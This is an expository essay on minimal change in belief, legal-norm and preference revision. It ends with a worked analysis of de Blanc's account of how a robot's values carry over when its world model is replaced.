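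To see how, rank the possible situations from the most to the least plausible in Ann's eyes:

1. The mayor is honest and his brother won the contract.
2. The mayor is honest and his brother did not win it.
3. The mayor is corrupt and his brother won the contract.
4. The mayor is corrupt and his brother did not win it.

A belief is more entrenched the further down the list one has to go to find it false. The story is already false in situation 2, while the conditional is first false in situation 3, so the conditional is more entrenched. When Ann learns that the mayor is corrupt, she moves to the most plausible situation where this is true, situation 3, in which the story is true and the conditional is false.

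Rott proves that such a pair of beliefs always exists if the new information is consistent, it contradicts a belief that is not among the person's least entrenched, and she does not forget everything else when she accepts it.

Ann's revision is sensible, since she held the conditional firmly only because she trusted the mayor. So the example counts against the principle, not against AGM theory. It also calls for caution about values, because people often take a small revision to mean giving up what they care about less. But someone who loses her religious faith may drop rules she would once have died for and keep a mild fondness for the hymns.

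### Can minimal change be defended?

Rott considers several ways to rescue the idea. One is to start from contraction, where losses are easier to compare because a contracted set is always part of the old set. A larger contraction is therefore closer to the original than a smaller one inside it. But this doesn't carry over to revision, because once Ann adds the new information, the larger set also gives her more new beliefs. Recovery doesn't help either, since it allows even the contraction after which Ann forgets everything, and it makes no difference to which revisions the theory permits.

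A more mathematical defence relies on theorems showing that anyone who obeys the full set of AGM postulates revises as if she moved to the nearest situations in some ranking. Rott replies that "nearest" is only an interpretation of the mathematics, which would work just as well if we called those situations the farthest. When new information contradicts a person's beliefs, the postulates don't limit how much she may lose, and he doubts that a theorem could produce such a limit.

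Craig Boutilier and Rott have also tried treating the ranking as part of a person's state of belief and changing the ranking as little as possible. This gives a definite answer, but it goes wrong over a series of revisions. Suppose someone with no opinions learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, then that Fred is not a bird. She ends up with no belief about Fred's colour. Someone else believes that Barney is French or Flemish, learns that he is not French, and then learns that he is not Flemish. He concludes that Barney is French. The smallest change to the ranking makes each new belief as weakly held as possible, so it is the first to be given up when the next surprise comes. A person who revised her values this way would be likely to lose her most recent moral lesson at the next difficulty.

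Rott proves that a person who minimizes only the loss of true beliefs must again have an opinion about everything. He also proves that she always loses some true beliefs when she corrects a mistake, unless she becomes omniscient. Suppose Ann wrongly believes that the park is closed and has no opinion about the café, which is in fact open. She is committed to "the park is closed or the café is open", which is true. Once she learns that the park is open, and still has no opinion about the café, she no longer believes that statement.

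These arguments are about what AGM theory does, and Rott declines to say whether people ought to be conservative. Maranhão and colleagues acknowledge his criticism but report that researchers generally still consider recovery necessary for economical change.

### Losses and gains

Schulte (2001), in *Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle*, treats losing beliefs and gaining beliefs as two separate kinds of change. A revision is minimal if no other revision makes less of one kind without making more of the other, a standard that economists call Pareto-optimality.

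Schulte's example is a cognitive scientist who believes that if SOAR, an AI system, is not intelligent, then no machine is. She has no other views on the subject. She then learns that SOAR is not intelligent. If she keeps her original belief, she loses no beliefs and gains the conclusion that no machine is intelligent. If she drops it, she loses a belief but avoids that conclusion. Schulte counts both revisions as minimal. AGM theory requires her to accept the conclusion, because the new information doesn't contradict anything she believed.

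People often face this choice in ethics. Suppose a man believes that if he may eat pigs, he may eat dogs, but has no settled view on whether he may eat either. A friend then convinces him that he may eat pigs. Under AGM theory, he should conclude that he may eat dogs, but many people in his place would instead drop the conditional and consider that the smaller change. Schulte's definition permits this revision but doesn't recommend it.

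Schulte proves that a revision is minimal in his sense if it meets three conditions. The revised beliefs must contain the new information, they must follow from the old beliefs together with the new information, and they must be the same as the old beliefs if the person already believed the information. When the information contradicts her old beliefs, the second condition excludes nothing, because a contradiction implies everything. Every revision that contains the information is then minimal, which returns us to Rott's first observation.

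The result is much better for belief bases. If only basic beliefs count, the new information is the only belief a person ever needs to add, so avoiding gains no longer conflicts with avoiding losses. Schulte shows that the minimal consistent revisions are those that remove just enough beliefs to make room for the new one and then add it. They don't force anyone to have an opinion about medieval weather. In the park example, the same approach makes {A, D} and {B, D} minimal repeals and excludes {D}, as one would expect.

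This still depends on how someone divides the list. If the council had enacted A, B and D as a single article, deleting that article would also remove the rule about dogs. A person's values don't come in numbered articles, so she has to decide which are independent before she can tell how much a revision changes.

### When the items are norms

Maranhão and colleagues take a case much like the park from Brazilian law. Suppose one rule makes Brasília the capital, and another requires the federal administration to be in the capital. The legislature then requires the administration to be in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule conflicts with the two old rules together but with neither alone, so the code could keep either old rule or drop both. A law that gives the capital money for government offices makes little sense if Brasília stays the capital. If the rule naming Brasília is dropped, the code no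 longer specifies a capital.

With beliefs, some fact would usually settle such a question. In Quine and Ullian's murder case, further evidence could show whether the brother-in-law lied, but no discovery will show which of the two Brazilian rules was false. Maranhão and colleagues therefore regard the several possible outcomes as a real feature of law that a logical model should represent, and they leave the choice to legal argument about purposes and values.

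Court decisions about police searches of mobile phones show that a conflict between legal rules can be resolved in several ways. The police may examine property if they have a search order, but they need a separate order to intercept communications. Stored text messages seem to be both property and communication. A Brazilian court classed them as communication in 2014 and as stored data in 2016. Germany's constitutional court also classed them as stored data. The United States Supreme Court kept the general power to search and made an exception for the digital content of phones.

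Maranhão and colleagues think an exception like this disturbs the other rules less than reclassifying the messages would. They describe the exception with an operation called refinement, which splits a rule into the cases that have some feature and the cases that lack it, and then deletes the first part. This captures well how a judge can change one result and leave the rest of the law alone. But the feature can be anything. A court could exempt phones because they contain details of people's private lives or because the defendant's phone is blue, and both would count as refinements, so the operation doesn't distinguish a reasoned exception from an ad hoc patch.

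Legislators can try to keep as many rules as possible or as many of the resulting duties and permissions as possible, and these aims can conflict. If a town deletes just one rule, the definition that makes a bicycle a vehicle, cyclists may no longer have to carry lights, keep to the speed limit or stop at red signals.

Recovery is even harder to defend for norms than for beliefs. Some logicians represent a norm as a pair, a condition and what the norm requires under that condition, instead of as a sentence that is true or false. As Maranhão and colleagues report, Guido Boella and two co-authors proved that in some logics for such norms, no contraction can satisfy both recovery and the other basic postulates. Suppose a keeper must lock the park gate at dusk in all weathers, and the council repeals the duty for rainy days. The duty for dry days can remain. If the council later restores the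 duty for rainy days, the original rule returns only if the logic allows reasoning by cases, from "if it rains" and "if it does not rain" to "in all weathers", and some of these logics don't.

### When there is no smallest change

The approaches so far assume that at least one smallest change exists, even if there are too many to choose from. In *Model Change for Description Logic Concepts*, Ozaki and Ribeiro (2026) show that sometimes none exists. Description logics are formal languages that computer scientists use to define concepts. Ozaki and Ribeiro ask whether someone can change a definition to cover a new case or exclude an old one, while otherwise changing what it covers as little as possible.

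In one of their examples, paraphrased here, a definition covers nothing, and someone wants it to cover a person with an endless line of ancestors. The language cannot express "endless" in a finite definition. She can write "has a parent", "has a parent who has a parent", and so on. These definitions all cover that person, but they also cover people she doesn't want to include, whose lines of ancestors end. Each longer definition covers fewer of those people, so it is a smaller change than the one before. She can always write a longer one, so there is no smallest change. Similarly, if money could be divided without limit, a council that had to set a fee below ten pounds, but as close to ten as possible, would have no closest fee to choose.

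In the simpler of the two languages, there is always a smallest way to exclude cases but not always a smallest way to include them. In the other language, which can also express "not", neither is guaranteed. Ozaki and Ribeiro guarantee both for this richer language by allowing only a finite vocabulary and finitely many cases at a time, each with a finite, tree-like structure. People who draft laws mostly work within similar limits, so they are more likely to face several smallest changes than none.

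## Reversing one preference in a ranking

Changing one comparison in a ranking often forces a change in another, whereas a council can repeal a rule and leave a gap in its code. Suppose a woman ranks an arthouse film (A) above a biopic (B), and the biopic above a comedy (C). Then she comes to prefer the comedy to the arthouse film. If she keeps her other two preferences, she will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so whichever film she picks, she would rather see another.

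Haret and Wallner use this example in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences* to ask how someone can accept a new preference without giving up more of her old ones than necessary. In their version, a streaming service has to rearrange the films on a customer's screen.

### Two smallest changes

Three rankings put C above A. The obvious way to measure how far each is from A-B-C is to count the pairs of films it reverses. Statisticians call this count the Kendall tau distance.

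| New ranking | Pairs it reverses | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| C-A-B | A and C, B and C | 2 |
| B-C-A | A and C, A and B | 2 |
| C-B-A | all three | 3 |

So the advice to change as little as possible rules out C-B-A but neither of the other two. The woman can keep one of her old preferences about the biopic, and the count is the same whichever she keeps.

Haret and Wallner prove that the tie remains under any measure that agrees with pair counting wherever pair counting finds a difference, provided it also meets some mild conditions. Two of these conditions produce the tie. The measure must not depend on what the films are called, and it must give the same distance in both directions. Going from A-B-C to B-C-A means moving the first film to the end, and so does going from C-A-B to A-B-C. These changes differ only in the films' names, so they have the same size. Since distance is the same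 in both directions, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally far from A-B-C.

She might try to stay neutral between C-A-B and B-C-A by keeping only what they share, which is that C is above A. But this also allows C-B-A, which she had excluded.

The problem grows with the length of the list. Grüne-Yanoff mentions a lunch menu with 23 items in *Preference change and conservatism* (2011). If a diner comes to prefer the item he ranked last to the one he ranked first, 22 different rankings tie for the smallest change, and each reverses 22 of the 253 pairs of items.

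If the two items are neighbours in the ranking, there is no tie, because he can swap them and leave everything else alone. Chomicki and Song, in *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision*, study preference revision in database searches, where a shopper may see from the results that she described her preferences badly. They call it a "hidden conflict" when a new preference contradicts a chain of old ones running through items it doesn't mention, as the preference for C over A contradicts the chain through B. They prove that there is exactly one smallest revision if there are no hidden conflicts and the new preferences form a single chain.

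### Ranking the comparisons

Haret and Wallner's solution is for the woman to rank her comparisons as well as the films. If she holds "A over B" more firmly than "B over C", she should move to C-A-B, and otherwise to B-C-A. They take the idea from the economist Amartya Sen, who suggested that people can settle conflicts among their preferences with preferences about those preferences.

For longer lists, they give a procedure in which she starts with the new preference and all the old ones that don't conflict with it. Then she goes through the old comparisons between neighbours, from the most to the least firmly held, and adds each one unless it would complete a circle. Suppose she began with A-B-C-D and now prefers C to A. The change doesn't affect D's place at the bottom, so she keeps it there. If "A over B" is her firmest comparison, she adds it next. She then has to leave out "B over C",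 which would complete a circle, and ends up with C-A-B-D.

They also prove the converse. If someone always builds her new ranking from the new preference and her old comparisons, and her choices in different revisions fit together in a certain way, then she revises as if she had a ranking of comparisons, which an observer could work out from those choices. This shows that her revisions are coherent, but not that she was right to hold one comparison more firmly than another.

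The solution assumes that she must accept the new preference and that no two comparisons are equally firm. An earlier version, *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021), allows ties. If she holds both comparisons equally firmly, she gives up both and has no opinion about how the biopic compares with the other films. This treats the two comparisons equally, but she gives up more than she has to.

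The solution also treats comparisons between neighbours as basic because they don't follow from the others. This needn't match how she formed her preferences. She may have seen A and C first, strongly preferred A, and later put B between them without much thought. "A over C" would then be the comparison she made, and the other two would be rough guesses.

People also leave many pairs uncompared, which can make revision easier. Grüne-Yanoff gives an example in which two diners prefer both Afghan and Chinese food to Bangladeshi. The first has no view about Afghan versus Chinese food, while the second prefers Afghan. Both then come to prefer Bangladeshi food to Afghan. The first can keep preferring Chinese to Bangladeshi and now has a complete ranking. The second has to give up either her preference for Chinese over Bangladeshi or her preference for Afghan over Chinese. Haret and Wallner's method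 starts from a complete ranking, so it treats both diners like the second.

### Why the preference changed

Haret and Wallner deliberately ignore where the new preference came from. But the woman usually knows why she changed her mind, and her reason can break the tie. If she found out that the arthouse film lasts four hours, A has dropped below C. She has learned nothing about the other two films, so her new ranking should be B-C-A. If she found out that her favourite director made the comedy, C has risen above A, and her ranking should be C-A-B.

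In both cases her preference changed because a belief did. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, distinguishes such changes from changes in taste. In one of his examples, a man isn't sure he wants to go to lunch with a friend who serves either takeaway pizza, which the man likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely stomach. Then his wife reminds him that they had lasagne last time, which makes him certain that it will be pizza, and he is glad to accept.

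Bradley uses a theory of the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the value of a prospect is the average value of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the guest values a pizza lunch at 4, a lasagne lunch at −8 and staying at home at 0. If pizza and lasagne are equally likely, the invitation is worth

½ × 4 + ½ × (−8) = −2

and he would rather stay at home. Once he is certain of pizza, it is worth 4. His ranking has reversed, although he likes pizza and lasagne exactly as much as before.

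Bradley's model requires what he calls rigid conditional preferences, meaning that what a person would prefer if a given thing were true doesn't change when she learns how likely that thing is. A guest who prefers to bring white wine if the host is serving fish, and red if it's meat, can phone the host and adopt whichever preference applies. Given this condition, her old preferences and new probabilities determine her new preferences. She doesn't need the maxim of minimal mutilation, and it could mislead her. News about the price of petrol might rightly reverse half of a family's ranking of holidays, and if they tried to reverse as few pairs as possible, they would keep some preferences they no longer had reason to hold.

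The condition can fail. Bradley's examples include someone who learns the effects of drinking too much by doing it, and someone who learns that there is a snake in the house by standing on it. Experiences like these may change what people want as well as what they believe.

Bradley's formula gives less guidance when basic values change. Grüne-Yanoff describes a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, but comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan after sampling both menus. Her tastes have changed but her beliefs haven't. She can use the formula to work out the consequences once she has given each restaurant a new score, but not to decide what score to give the Bangladeshi one.

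The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson addressed such cases in 1995, with a theory modelled on AGM theory. It covers four kinds of change: a person can adopt a new preference, give one up, add an option to those she is considering, or remove an option. When she adopts a new preference, she should look for the set of preferences that includes it and is most similar to her current set. She may also name some options that she is more willing to move. As Grüne-Yanoff describes the method, she first changes as little as possible among the options she has not named, and then as little as possible overall.

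This lets her use what she knows about why her preference changed. If the Afghan food has disappointed her, she can name the Afghan restaurant. Her preference for Bangladeshi over Chinese then has priority, and she arrives at B-C-A. If the Chinese food has surprised her, she names the Chinese restaurant and arrives at C-A-B.

Grüne-Yanoff objects that Hansson's method cannot easily handle preferences that should change together. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar, perhaps because both have a Pakistani chef. If she now prefers the Chinese restaurant to one of them, that may be a reason to prefer it to the other. Grüne-Yanoff thinks the largest change, C-B-A, would then be right. But C-A-B also puts the Chinese restaurant above both others, and it keeps her preference between those two. So the similarity seems to break the tie in favor of C-A-B rather than justify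 the largest change.

A better example for his purpose is a diner who ranked the three restaurants from spiciest to mildest. After a stomach operation, she wants the mildest food she can find. She should then reverse the whole ranking, and it would be bad advice to tell her to keep one of her old comparisons.

### How strong the preferences are

Counting reversed pairs ignores how strong each preference is. To take strength into account, suppose the woman gives each film a score. She now has to score C at least as high as A, and she wants to minimize the sum of the squared changes to her scores.

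If the scores of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, she has no reason to change B. She must close the gap of 10 between A and C, and the sum of squared changes is smallest if she moves each of them by 5, which gives 25 + 25 = 50. Moving only one of them would give 100. A and C therefore meet at 5, and B ranks first with 9. If the scores were 10, 1 and 0, A and C would again meet at 5, but B would rank last with 1.

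When she breaks the remaining tie in favour of C, she gets B-C-A in the first case and C-A-B in the second. Pair counting doesn't decide between these two rankings, and in each case she keeps the comparison with the wider gap. She would reach the same rankings by Haret and Wallner's method if she held comparisons with wider gaps more firmly.

But this requires scores that show how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. With scores of 10, 6 and 0, A and C meet at 5 and B comes top. If she had recorded the same ranking as 100, 36 and 0 (the squares of those numbers), A and C would meet at 50 and B would come last. So she needs to know that the gap between A and B is smaller than the gap between B and C, and few people know this about their values.

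It also isn't obvious why she should square the changes. If she adds them up without squaring, the total is 10 wherever A and C meet between 0 and 10, and B may end up first or last. Squaring breaks the tie because two medium changes then add up to less than one big one. But sometimes one big change is right. Suppose the scores are 10, 1 and 0, and she finds out that A, the arthouse film, is four hours long and in a language she doesn't speak. She should lower A below 0 and leave the others alone, which gives B-C-A. The smallest squared change would instead raise C, the comedy, by 5 points, though she has learned nothing good about it.

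Grüne-Yanoff compares three measures of change: the number of reversed pairs, the number of options whose scores change, and the total change in scores. They disagree even in simple cases. Take the ranking A-B-C-D, and suppose again that C must come above A. Moving A to the bottom changes only one score but reverses three pairs. In the three-restaurant case with equally spaced scores, the total change is the same for all three new rankings, so the third measure doesn't even rule out C-B-A.

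He prefers to count pairs partly because of his reasons for avoiding unnecessary change. It takes effort to work out new preferences and live by them, and people need fairly stable preferences to make long-term plans. He thinks the effort and disruption depend mostly on how many comparisons a person has to change. That is plausible for someone who has compared each pair separately. But a diner who just has a good or bad impression of each restaurant can lower her opinion of one, and all the comparisons that involve it will change without further effort.

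### The same values under another description

The diner who turned against spicy food reversed three pairs but changed only one thing about her standard for judging restaurants, so the size of her revision depends on how we describe her preferences.

The problem also arises outside rankings. Suppose a mother holds that Paul must be home by ten (P), that Quinn must (Q) and that Ruth must (R). Someone else could describe her rules by saying that Paul must be home by ten, that he has this curfew if and only if Quinn does, and that he has it if and only if Ruth does. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one is committed to the other.

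Now Paul persuades her that his curfew is pointless. She could lift only his or lift all three.

| Description of her rules | Changes if she lifts only Paul's curfew | Changes if she lifts all three |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 1 | 3 |
| P, "P if and only if Q", "P if and only if R" | 3 | 1 |

In the first description, lifting only Paul's curfew is the smaller change. In the second, lifting only his curfew makes all three statements false, because Paul no longer has a curfew or the same rule as Quinn or Ruth. Lifting all three curfews makes only the first statement false, since the children still have the same rule.

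Philosophers of science met this problem in 1974, while trying to define what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another. Karl Popper had proposed a definition that compared the theories' true and false consequences. David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved, by an argument much like Rott's about revisions, that on Popper's definition no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Tichý suggested counting mistakes instead. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, someone who thinks it is cold, rainy and windy has made one mistake, and someone who thinks it is cold, dry and still has made three.

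Miller replied by inventing two words. He called weather "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first person is wrong on all three points, while the second is wrong only about the heat.

Miller defined "Minnesotan" using "hot" and "rainy", but someone who grew up with Miller's words could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan", so there is no logical reason to prefer either vocabulary. Defenders of the ordinary words have to appeal to something else, such as the fact that rain has causes and effects that scientists can study, while Minnesotan weather is a mixture of hot, wet days and cold, dry ones.

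The best candidate for a privileged description of someone's values is one that follows that person's own reasons. If the mother set each curfew separately, after thinking about each child's age and friends, the first description fits her better, and she can lift only Paul's curfew. If she chose one rule because she thinks treating her children differently is unfair, the second fits her better, and she should lift all three. Belief bases work the same way, since they list only what a person holds independently.

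This reply is convincing, but it may not give her an answer. If she cares about fairness as well as each child's safety, her list contains five items: P, Q, R and the two statements about equal treatment. Three of the five become false whether she lifts only Paul's curfew or all the curfews. She has to decide how much fairness matters compared with safety, and counting won't help her do that.

People may also be unsure of their reasons, or choose a description because they like the result. A club that has always excluded women could describe admitting them as one small change to its membership rules, or as the end of a dozen traditions that depend on its being all-male. Members who want to keep women out can choose the second description and say they are only being cautious.

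### One change after another

Small changes can also go wrong in sequence. Suppose the woman with the three films moves from A-B-C to C-A-B, and a week later goes back to preferring the arthouse film (A) to the comedy (C). The smallest change is to A-C-B, which reverses one pair, whereas returning to A-B-C would reverse two. She has then changed her mind about A and C and changed it back, but she now prefers the comedy to the biopic (B), which she didn't at the start.

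When applied to beliefs, Boutilier's method of changing a person's ranking of situations as little as possible is called natural revision. When she learns something, she moves the most plausible situations in which it is true to the top and leaves the rest of the order alone. In the previous section, someone who used this method forgot that Fred was red. The example comes from the computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, and Booth and Meyer (2011) use it in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* to explain what goes wrong.

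In the original version, observers see for themselves that the animal is red before an expert tells them it isn't a bird, so they should still believe it is red. At first, they consider red birds and other birds equally plausible. They consider non-birds less plausible, whether red or not. When they see that the animal is red, they move red birds to the top and change nothing else, which leaves red non-birds level with other non-birds. So when the expert rules out birds, they no longer have an opinion about the colour.

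Booth and Meyer's repair, restrained revision, adds one step. Whenever a person learns something, she also breaks every tie in its favour, throughout the ranking. Red non-birds then move ahead of other non-birds, so the observers remember the colour. Booth and Meyer prove that this is the most conservative method that meets their conditions. One condition is that a person should keep what she has just learned if the next piece of news, by itself, would have left it possible.

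A bolder method puts every situation in which the news is true above every situation in which it is false. This also preserves the belief about the bird's colour, but Booth and Meyer show that it gives too much weight to recent news. Tourists in a wildlife park see a red creature too far away to identify. A local man tells them that, since it is red, it must be a bird. It comes closer and is clearly not a bird. They should conclude that the man was wrong, but under the bolder method they keep his more recent claim and decide that the creature isn't red.

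Restrained revision gets this case right but has trouble with another of Darwiche and Pearl's examples. Detectives believe that John or Mary committed a murder, but not both. They find persuasive evidence against John, and then against Mary. Darwiche and Pearl think the detectives should conclude that both were involved. Under restrained revision, they conclude that Mary did it and John didn't.

Liberatore (2023) argues in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* that natural revision is sometimes correct. Suppose Bruno's cat escapes at a railway station, and he believes it has run into the street. There he hears meowing from under a parked pickup truck. Then someone phones to say that the cat is inside the station. Bruno should still believe that he heard meowing. But if he had only seen something move under the truck, and had taken it for a cat because his own was missing,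 then after the call he should no longer be sure that it was a cat.

In both versions Bruno accepts one thing, then a second, and then the opposite of the first. He should keep the second belief in one version and drop it in the other, so no method that uses only the order of the news can be right in both. Liberatore explains that in natural revision, a person accepts news only under the conditions they currently believe to hold. That suits what Bruno thought he saw, which depended on the cat being outside, but it doesn't suit the sound.

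The same thing can happen when the order runs from best to worst instead of from most to least plausible. Suppose a woman looking for a flat wants to live in the city centre and doesn't care about noise. Then a friend convinces her that quiet matters. If she changes her ranking as little as possible, she puts quiet central flats above noisy central ones but still ranks quiet and noisy suburban flats equally. Later she decides she would rather live in the suburbs, and finds that she doesn't care about noise there.

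That would be a mistake if her friend had convinced her that she sleeps badly near traffic, since the suburbs have traffic too. But if the friend had convinced her to look for a balcony because the centre has no parks, she could reasonably stop caring about balconies when she turns to the suburbs, where there are parks everywhere.

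## A robot whose corridor is longer than it thought

In the examples so far, people changed how they valued things that were still there afterwards, such as three films or a set of park rules. Some discoveries instead remove the valued thing from our picture of the world. Suppose a robot has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the robot later adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal refers to something that its new physics doesn't include.

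The example comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent's ontology, here, is the set of things and states it uses to describe the world. De Blanc says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

In his much simpler worked example, a robot believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to step past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function, which scores each state by how desirable it is, assigns 0, 0, 0 and 1 to the four cells. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells, so it needs five scores in place of the four it gave to a corridor that doesn't exist.

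De Blanc thinks the robot should go to the right end of the longer corridor. At a stretch, he would accept the fourth cell, since the corridor is longer than the robot expected. He wanted a general procedure that would give similarly sensible answers when nobody can look at the corridor and see what to do.

### Making each model predict the other

De Blanc's procedure looks for a map, φ, from the new cells to the old ones. The map is probabilistic, so it can match one new cell partly to one old cell and partly to another. The value of a new cell is then the average of the old values, weighted by these probabilities:

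U′(new cell) = Σ φ(old cell | new cell) × U(old cell)

He wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels the states. φ should pair their states off exactly if the models have the same structure, and come close to doing so if their structures are nearly the same. He expected the old and new models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

To find φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction. He writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse, and it is called ψ here. With both maps, the robot can use its old model to make predictions about the new corridor. To predict the result of a step to the right, it translates its position into the old model with φ, works out where the step leads in that model, and translates the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, this matches the new model's direct prediction. The new model should predict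 the old one in the same way, and the two models should agree about what the robot will see.

De Blanc measures disagreement by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p is the true probability distribution and q is the predicted one, it is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log [p(i) / q(i)]

The divergence is zero if the prediction is exactly right and infinite if it assigns zero probability to something that can happen. Every step in the corridor has only one possible result, so the divergence for a step is −log of the predicted probability of that result. With natural logarithms, a probability of ½ gives a divergence of 0.69 and a probability of ⅒ gives 2.3.

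The best pair of maps is the one with the smallest total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

Here Tˣ is a table of where action x leads from each cell, A is a table of what the robot sees in each cell, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. The terms for what the robot sees follow de Blanc's description in words rather than his printed formula, which has ψA₀φ and φA₁ψ. Those products are undefined because the tables' dimensions don't match.

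He searched by hill climbing, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total. The best of ten runs gave this map:

| New cell | Old cell it matches |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new values are therefore 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the robot goes to the right end, as de Blanc hoped.

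### Why the middle cell divides

The robot's eyesight helps to match the new right end to the old one. If φ matched the new fourth cell to the old right end, the robot would be certain to see the right end from there. It doesn't see the right end from that cell, so the divergence would be infinite. This rules out the answer de Blanc was barely willing to accept.

The middle cell divides because neither of the old middle cells predicts it well. If φ matched it entirely to the old second cell, the old model would predict that a step left from the middle takes the robot to the left end, when it only takes the robot to the second cell of the longer corridor. Matching it entirely to the old third cell causes the same mistake for steps to the right. If p is the share that goes to the old second cell, the total penalty for these two steps is −log p − log(1 − p) plus a term that doesn't depend on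 p. This total is smallest when p is ½. The corridor is symmetric, so the slight difference between 0.503 and 0.496 probably comes from an imprecise search.

Even the best maps don't predict the middle cell very well. For a step left from there, the old model gives a probability of about 0.51 to the left end and only 0.36 to the cell where the robot actually arrives. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the ends, and the old second and third cells return to themselves with probability about 0.85. But the new middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.28, so it is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours than as itself.

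### The goal is not in the formula

De Blanc's procedure minimizes the mismatch between two models of the world, not the change in the robot's values that a distance between rankings would measure. The utility function doesn't appear in the formula, so φ is the same whatever the robot wants.

This has the advantage that the robot, unlike the club members who wanted to keep women out, cannot choose a description because it likes the result. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, usually do include values when they compare states. *BIFROST* (2026) explains that two states are equivalent, in the standard sense called bisimulation, only if they yield the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to a distance between states of two different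 decision problems. De Blanc's robot couldn't use such a measure, because it is still trying to find out the rewards in the new corridor.

But ignoring the goal causes trouble when the goal isn't at one of the ends. Suppose the robot wanted to stand in the second cell, so its old values were 0, 1, 0, 0. Its new values are 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0. The 0.503 measures how well two models predict each other. It doesn't express uncertainty about where the robot is, since the robot can know for certain that it is in the middle cell, and there is no hidden fact about which old cell the middle one really was. Yet the robot will use 0.503 as a measure of how good the middle cell is. It will therefore prefer a 51% chance of the second cell and a 49% chance of nothing to standing in the middle for certain, though nothing in its original goal supports that preference.

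The procedure also cannot distinguish between robots that have the same values for different reasons. One robot wants to avoid both ends, and another wants to be as close as possible to the centre. In the four-cell corridor, both value the cells at 0, 1, 1, 0. For the five-cell corridor, De Blanc's map gives both robots almost exactly 0, 1, 1, 1, 0. That is right for the robot that avoids the ends, but the other should now value only the middle cell, so its values should be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

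Some philosophers and scientists doubt that anyone can separate an agent's values from its model so neatly. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of what humans and other animals value may lie in how they divide up the possibilities, not only in how they score them. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes a framework in which an agent's goal shapes both its description of the world and its rewards. If the robot's designers divided the corridor into four cells because those differences mattered to them, redrawing the cells already changes something they cared about.

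Small losses can also build up over several discoveries. Suppose the robot that wanted the second cell accepts the values 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0, and then learns that the corridor has only four cells after all. If it translates these values back with ψ, it gets 0, 0.851, 0.142, 0. It has returned to its old model but not to its old values, like the woman who changed her mind about two films and changed it back. De Blanc's plan avoids this because the programmers write one utility function for one model and translate it directly into all the others before they turn the agent on. The agent's values then always come from the original function, however crude its model was.

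### Ten positions become a hundred

In 2013 Thomas Colthurst, a reader of de Blanc's paper, objected that a goal can survive translation but still be distorted. He imagined a robot on a line with positions 0 to 9 that values each position at its own number, so it wants to reach the far end. Then it learns to see ten times more finely and finds that there are 100 positions, 0 to 99. If φ matches each new position to the old one that contains it, every position from 40 to 49 has the value 4, and position 50 has the value 5. The value now rises only at every tenth position, so a robot at 90 has no reason to go on to 99.

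Colthurst would prefer the value of position x to be x/10. He proposed that the robot consider every utility function whose average over each group of ten new positions equals the old value, and choose the most plausible one. (Strictly, x/10 fails this test, since it averages 4.45 over positions 40 to 49. But x/10 − 0.45 passes and leads to the same choices.)

Colthurst suggested three marks of plausibility. A smooth function gives similar values to states that the robot can easily move between. A symmetrical one doesn't change when the states are rearranged in a way that preserves the effects of the robot's actions. A simple one is easy to calculate with a short, fast program. He called these meta-preferences and thought the designer had to supply them along with the goal.

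Smoothness helps with some goals and spoils others, so the robot has to know which kind it has. Suppose it is carrying a refugee to a border at position 5, so the old values are 0 up to position 4 and 1 from position 5 onwards. In the finer model, the value should still jump at the border, which is now at position 50. A smoother function would make 49 better than 41, though both are on the wrong side of the border.

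One reply to Colthurst is that de Blanc's map is probabilistic, so the values need not rise in steps. If φ gradually shifts its probabilities from one old position to the next, the values will rise gradually too. The corridor example partly supports this. A robot that valued the four cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3 would value the five at about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. These values have no flat stretches, but they rise unevenly. An even rise would give 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. Nobody has shown that de Blanc's criterion would make the values rise gradually across a hundred positions. The robot might also move only a tenth as far in each time step, and de Blanc left time steps of different sizes as an open problem.

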